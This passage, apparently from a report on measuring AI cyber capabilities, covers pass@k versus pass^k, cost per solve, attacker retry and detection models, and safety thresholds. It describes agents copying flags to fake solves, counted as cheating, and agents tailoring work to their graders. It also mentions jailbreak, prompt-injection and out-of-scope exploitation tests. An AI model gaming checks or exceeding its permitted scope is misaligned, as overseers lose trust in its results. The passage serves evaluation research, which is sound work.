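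$$\text{CCI}(T,G) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i F_i(T,G)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are equal by default.

Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 32 flags on 50 contest tasks, compared with 24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had a lower average CTFJudge score. Shao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a less systematic approach. That may well be right, but an agent with an original and effective attack could also lose marks for departing from the expert's write-up.

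Shao and colleagues support their score by reporting that successful attempts generally got high marks and failed ones got lower marks. This is weaker evidence than DeepRed's comparison with human raters, because the judge reads a summary that includes the outcomes of the agent's commands. The judge may give high marks partly because the summary shows that the attack worked.

### What judges can miss

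Judges can use commands and outputs to trace where a flag came from, but they can't check whether the agent remembered something it never mentioned. They may also believe an agent's confident but mistaken account of its own exploit, so Lovelace and colleagues ask for direct evidence.

A judge may also share the blind spots of the agent it is judging. Wijayadi and colleagues used Codex with GPT-5.6 to label how much the security fixes had helped in 26 successful attempts, 20 of which were made by that same agent. This didn't affect the scores, since people had checked the exploits, but the labels would be more convincing with a second judge from another developer.

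An agent that considers how it is scored may also tailor its work to the verifier or the judge, and the record may not show that it did.

Evaluators can limit these problems by having people check a random sample of verdicts, with enough acceptances and rejections to estimate both types of error. *ExploitGym*'s sample was well balanced for this purpose, with 30 attempts of one kind and 28 of the other, but a larger sample would have given a much narrower range for Claude Code's error rate.

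### Scoring a false solve after finding it

Evaluators who find a false solve must still decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and the verifier accepts three, but a reviewer finds that the agent copied the flag in one of the three. The pass@5 estimate depends on how the evaluators score that attempt.

| Treatment of the false solve | Attempts (n) | Successes (c) | pass@5 |
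|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a success | 10 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Drop the attempt | 9 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Count it as a failure | 10 | 2 | 0.78 |

With g and f again as the chances of a genuine and a false solve on one attempt, the three treatments estimate different quantities:

$$\text{success: } 1-(1-g-f)^k \qquad \text{drop: } 1-\left(1-\frac{g}{1-f}\right)^k \qquad \text{failure: } 1-(1-g)^k$$

Counting a false solve as a failure is usually the best choice for a published score, because the score then measures how often an agent that sometimes takes shortcuts does what the task was meant to test. Counting it as a success measures how often the verifier accepts the agent's work, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

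Scoring a copied flag as a failure may understate what the agent could do without the shortcut, because it might have been able to capture the flag legitimately. Dropping the attempt allows for this by assuming that the agent would have succeeded as often on that attempt as on the others. Nobody can check this assumption from the existing runs, and it is especially doubtful if the agent took the shortcut because its legitimate attack was failing.

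Dropping attempts can also leave a task with no score, as when all ten attempts copied the flag. If the evaluators then exclude that task, the benchmark's average no longer covers the same tasks for every agent. It is better to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

Lovelace and colleagues exclude runs ruined by outside faults and runs in which the agent was still making progress when it reached its limit on turns or decisions. Excluding the second kind makes sense for studying why agents get stuck, their main interest, but a success rate under a fixed budget should count those runs as failures.

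How false solves are scored can matter far more than it does in the ten-attempt example. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours when it dropped those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

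## Which score answers which question

After deciding which attempts count as successes, evaluators must choose a score. In December 2024, UK AISI tested o1 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three apprentice-level tasks about working inside an operating system. US AISI and UK AISI report a pass@10 of 60% for both models, but a pass@1 of 60% for o1 and 13% for Claude. (Solving two of the three tasks would give 67%, so the reported pass@10 seems slightly off.) On these tasks, the models are equally useful to someone who can try ten times, but o1 is much more useful to someone who can try only once.

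### Average success and success every time

Average success is another name for pass@1. Multiplied by the number of attempts, it gives the expected number of successes.

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task with independent attempts it equals p^k. Evaluators can estimate it by counting groups, as they do for pass@k. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

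$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. The plug-in estimate, 0.8^3, is 0.51. On average, plug-in estimates are too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k. The pass@3 estimate for the same record is 1, because with only two failures, every group of three contains a success.

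Evaluators average pass^k over tasks. The invented tasks A, B and C, with ten, three and zero successes in ten attempts, give a pass^3 of 34%, a pass@1 of 43% and a pass@3 of 57%. On *Cybench*, o1 had a pass^10 of 32.5% and a pass@10 of 45%.

Pass^k becomes very demanding as k grows. An agent needs a success rate of about 99.9% per attempt to have a 90% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

### Success at a set reliability

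Evaluators can also choose a success rate, such as 80%, and ask which tasks the agent solves at least that often. Ten attempts per task can be too few to tell. An agent that solves a task in eight of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97% (the 95% exact interval). Even ten out of ten shows only that the rate is probably above 74%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 80% would take 14 successes in a row.

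AISI's measure of task length at 80% success, called a time horizon, avoids judging each task separately. The choice of 80% makes a large difference. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

$$p = \frac{8}{8+t}$$

The model's time horizon is 2 hours at 80% reliability and 8 hours at 50%. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, its 50% horizon is about 111 hours.

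The choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold may matter less for measuring the trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the 80% horizon's doubling time to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

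### Cost per solve

If each attempt costs a dollars and succeeds independently with chance p, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j\,p\,(1-p)^{j-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

so the expected cost per solve is a/p. An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $20 per solve. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't change this ratio, because it reduces the expected spending and the chance of a solve by the same factor.

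Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, since they tend to run until the budget is gone. If a success costs $a_s$ and a failure $a_f$, the expected cost per solve is

$$a_s + a_f\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a successful run costs $10, a failed run costs $40 and 20% of runs succeed, each solve costs an average of $170, because there are four failed runs for every successful one. Counting only the successful runs would give $10.

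Published cost figures don't always make clear whether they include failed runs. Irregular writes that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber were substantially less expensive than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming equal prices per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanies the model, gives Irregular's estimate that GPT-6 Astra's cost "per successful solution" was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that estimate leaves out failed runs, it probably understates the saving, because GPT-6 Astra also failed less often.

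A benchmark's cost per solve is harder to define. Averaging a/p over tasks gives an infinite result if any task is impossible for the agent, so dividing total spending by the number of tasks solved is more practical. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the project's cost at $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per exploit, although the money apparently also paid for scanning and patches.

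### The argument from the attacker's retries

Evaluators often report pass@k for hacking because attackers can try again. The full argument has four premises:

1. One success is enough for the attacker.
2. The attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded.
3. The attacker can afford the failures.
4. The attacker can repeat the attempt under the same conditions.

If all four are true and the attempts are independent, pass@k is exactly the chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts.

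One success is enough to steal a password database, but some attacks need several successes in a row. If an intrusion has five stages, each with an 80% chance of success and no retries, the whole attack works 33% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists consistency as one of three skills that past incidents of severe harm required, because it lets an attacker do more damage or stay hidden. An attacker could still repeat the whole operation, and ten independent tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success. One success is therefore enough if an attempt means the complete attack, but not if it means a single stage.

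US AISI and UK AISI say they use pass@N, their name for pass@k, because for many tasks a user can efficiently check whether the agent has succeeded and keep trying until it does. Their agents also had a tool for checking answers. On some tasks where a user could easily check the result, the agent could continue after a wrong answer, so it could also retry within each attempt.

Attackers can't always tell whether an attempt succeeded, since a stolen file may be a decoy and a suspected flaw may be harmless. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker recognises only a share r of the successes, the chance of a recognised success within k attempts falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^k. With p = 20% and ten attempts, that chance is 89% if the attacker recognises every success and 65% if the attacker misses half of them.

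### Detection, patches and price

Detection is probably the most serious objection to using pass@k for attacks on live systems. Suppose the defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out. The chance of success within k attempts is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}\left[1-\big((1-p)(1-d)\big)^k\right]$$

The table gives the chance of eventual success for an attacker who continues until the attack works or the defenders step in.

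| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Agent with a 5% chance per attempt | Agent with a 50% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

If nobody is watching, the two agents are equally dangerous given enough attempts. If defenders notice every failure, each agent's chance of success is its pass@1. Between these extremes, even modest detection lowers the unreliable agent's chance far more.

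GPT-6 Astra may not be much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at escaping notice. It averaged a 52% success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better in both of the other categories of short challenge.

Attackers can get around much of this by rehearsing on a private copy. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt has a 99% chance of producing a working exploit within 100 rehearsals. If that exploit has a 70% chance of working on the real target, the attacker succeeds about 70% of the time with a single live attempt.

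The copy has to resemble the target, though. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser, the model had a working exploit after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI reports that the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release, so the difference only delayed the attack.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. If an attacker tries once at each of 1,000 companies, with a 1% chance of success each time, ten attacks succeed on average, even if every company locks the attacker out after one failure. Average success is the right score for estimating this total. But the attempts may share a cause of failure. If all the companies have installed the same patch, an exploit that fails at one may fail at all.

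Crashes and patches also break the assumption that conditions stay the same. If a failed exploit crashes a server and it stays down, the attacker can't try again, and a company may happen to fix the flaw between attempts. In the detection formula, d can stand for the chance that a failure ends the attack for any such reason. Rehearsal helps with crashes because the attacker can restart a copy, but not with a patch that arrives before the live attempt.

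Cost limits the number of attempts, k, even when there is no risk of detection. An attacker who pays $50 per attempt and has a 5% chance of success spends $1,000 per solve on average, which is too much for some targets and trivial for others. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less on their tests than it would have cost to have a person do the same tasks, and they warn that their results may understate what models could do for someone willing to spend more. They suggest choosing the number of attempts to match realistic threats, partly by comparing costs.

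The relevant k rises as the price of an attempt falls. With $500 and attempts at $50 each, an attacker using the 5% agent can make ten attempts and has a 40% chance of success. If the price falls to $5, the attacker can afford 100 attempts and the chance rises to 99%. A pass@10 score that reflects what an attacker can afford today may therefore greatly underestimate the attacker's chance of success a year later.

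The argument for pass@k is strong for work that attackers can do in private, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. For attacks on a monitored network, pass@k is usually too high unless the attacker can rehearse, and pass@1 or a score that penalises detection is more informative.

### Defenders and unattended agents

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on more than whether the user is an attacker or a defender. A company searching its own code for flaws can retry as freely as any attacker, because it has a private copy, no alarms to avoid and often a crash to confirm each discovery. But the company wants to find every flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

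Recall, the share of existing flaws that an agent finds, measures this better. ETV Bharat reports a recall of 40.3% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32% for GPT-6 Astra on a new benchmark of website attacks.

Retries also add false reports, which recall doesn't count. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each scan has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw and produces 20 new false reports.

| Scans | Real flaws found | False reports | Reports to read per real flaw |
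|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 97 | 200 | 3.1 |

Running ten scans is worthwhile if people can check the reports quickly. For its Firefox work with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence and reproducible tests with its reports, which should have made checking much faster. If each report takes a day to check, a company may prefer one scan, and the most useful score is the cost per confirmed flaw, including the reviewers' time.

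Pass^k is the right score for a defence when a single failure is enough to do the damage. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The resulting score is one minus the attacker's pass@n. OpenAI (2024) also focused on the worst cases, scoring o1 against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

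A small gain in average resistance can greatly raise the chance of resisting repeated attacks. Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that average resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If the attacks were independent, the chance of resisting all of 100 attacks would rise from 2% to 81%.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that works without supervision. In one test, GPT-6 Cyber had the opportunity to exploit a service outside its permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left the service alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in all runs with them. At 99.93%, it would have about a 50% chance of completing 1,000 such runs without a violation. Ordinary work probably presents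 this kind of opportunity less often than a test designed around it, so the real risk per run should be lower.

### What laboratories and institutes report

In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts per hacking task and o1 twelve, according to their system cards. In recent evaluations, the number of attempts varies much more, even within a single card.

| Evaluator and test | Attempts and budget | Score |
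|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1, 2024 | 10 attempts, with 100 messages each in the American test | pass@10, with some pass@1 results |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking on contest tasks | 16 attempts | pass@12 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking on *CVE-Bench* | 3 attempts | pass@1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking on cyber ranges | 16 attempts | Pass if any attempt succeeds |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench | 5 attempts | Share of milestones reached in any attempt |
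| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra on *ExploitGym* | A token limit but no time limit | Share of tasks solved through the intended flaw |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench | 4 attempts | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 on *Cybench* | 30 attempts | pass@1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview on *Cybench* | 10 attempts | pass@1 |
| AISI, expert-level contest tasks, 2026 | 5 attempts of up to 50 million tokens | Average success |
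| AISI, time horizon, 2026 | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | Task length at 80% success |
| AISI, The Last Ones, 2026 | 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens | Number of full solves |

OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on *CVE-Bench* to measure whether the model can consistently find flaws that its experts consider fairly straightforward. A consistent model costs less per discovery and may evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

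The card is less clear about contest tasks. It describes 16 attempts per task and a pass@12 over "the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt. If OpenAI used the standard estimator, a task solved once in 16 attempts would score 0.75. If it picked the best 12 attempts, the same task would score 1, and the result would be a pass@16. For a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the expected score is 0.46 with the standard estimator and 0.56 with the best 12 attempts.

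By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its contest tasks and *CVE-Bench* because models were scoring too close to the maximum. One replacement, ExploitBench, has 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine and 16 milestones for each, such as leaking a memory address. Each flaw gets five attempts, and its score counts every milestone reached in any of them. If one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 6 and another reaches 1 to 4 and 7 to 9, the flaw scores 9 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than seven. Running arbitrary code in any attempt earns full marks for the flaw.

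GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI thinks may be too high because the model could have seen some of the flaws in training. On a newer set of flaws, from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*

For SRE-Bench, the Astra card describes pass@4 as the maximum accuracy of any of four trials. OpenAI almost certainly counted a task as solved if any of its four trials succeeded. The description could also mean the score of the best of four complete passes, but that score would be very unlikely to reach the reported 99.2%. With 262 tasks and an average of 88.0%, luck would move a single pass by only about two points.

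Anthropic reports average success on 35 of the 40 tasks in *Cybench* (Zhang et al.). Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100%, so their pass@k and pass^k are also 100% for any k up to the number of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% over 30 attempts per task, which leaves its reliability uncertain. Its pass^30 would be 94% if its failures were all on two tasks, but zero if it failed every task at least once.

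The British institute used pass@10 for its main results in 2024 and now publishes average success, the 80% time horizon and the number of times a model completes a cyber range. Average success can't be higher than pass@10 for the same attempts, so comparing an old pass@10 with a new average would understate progress. The 2024 report gives o1's pass@10 on apprentice-level tasks as 46% in one place and 36% in another. A table of successes per task, like the one the American institute published, would have let readers check which figure was right.

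### Crossing a safety threshold

The choice of score matters most when a company uses it to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It is Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

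Neither definition, as given in the two system cards, specifies a number of attempts, a budget or a success rate. The cards set k separately for each benchmark, and the rules can change between models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adjusted the ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, which raised scores slightly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its rules to get a particular result, but the definitions alone wouldn't prevent a company from doing so.

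A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a company will tighten its safeguards if a model passes at least half of 15 attack scenarios. The agent always succeeds on three scenarios and never on another three. On each attempt, it has a 50% chance of success on each of four others and a 10% chance on each of the remaining five.

| Score | Expected result | Reaches 50%? |
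|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 74% | Yes |
| Average success | 37% | No |
| Solved in all of three attempts | 23% | No |
| True success rate of at least 80% | 20% | No |

GPT-5.4 Thinking's result on OpenAI's cyber ranges was close to the first row. It passed 11 of 15 scenarios (73%), with a pass requiring only one success in 16 attempts. An agent with that score could be fairly reliable, or it could succeed only occasionally on many of the scenarios.

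The rule also makes small differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, and OpenAI calls the newer model's result a step down. The results differ on one scenario, which involves getting past a firewall. If both models had a 5% chance of passing it on each attempt, then about half the time exactly one of them would pass.

OpenAI handles some of this uncertainty cautiously, by setting "canary" thresholds on its benchmarks as early warnings. GPT-5.4 Thinking met all of them, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High capability and treated it as High. The card adds that strong results on all three benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High.

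Under such a policy, a score that counts a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds makes sense, because it is less likely to miss a rare but dangerous ability. It would be weaker evidence that the model can do something dependably.

OpenAI used benchmarks and expert judgement together for the Critical level, which is above High. It had rated the GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

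The expert tests included the browser attack and a successful attack on a well-protected operating system, which took up to 12 hours. A single success shows that a model can do something, regardless of k, but two targets are weak evidence for "many". OpenAI also had its benchmark results, and the model found unknown flaws in several of Irregular's real targets.

Failures are harder to interpret if the reader doesn't know k, the number of attempts per challenge. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges in FrontierCyber. If the model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have a 70% chance of failing all seven challenges with one attempt at each, but only a 3% chance with ten.

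A company could set these rules before testing. For example, it could commit to treating a model as Critical if it breaks into at least three of ten named systems, given 20 attempts at each and a budget of $10,000 per attempt. The company would also need to decide how much uncertainty to accept, because a model that failed all 20 attempts at a system could still have a success rate of up to 14% (the one-sided 95% upper limit).
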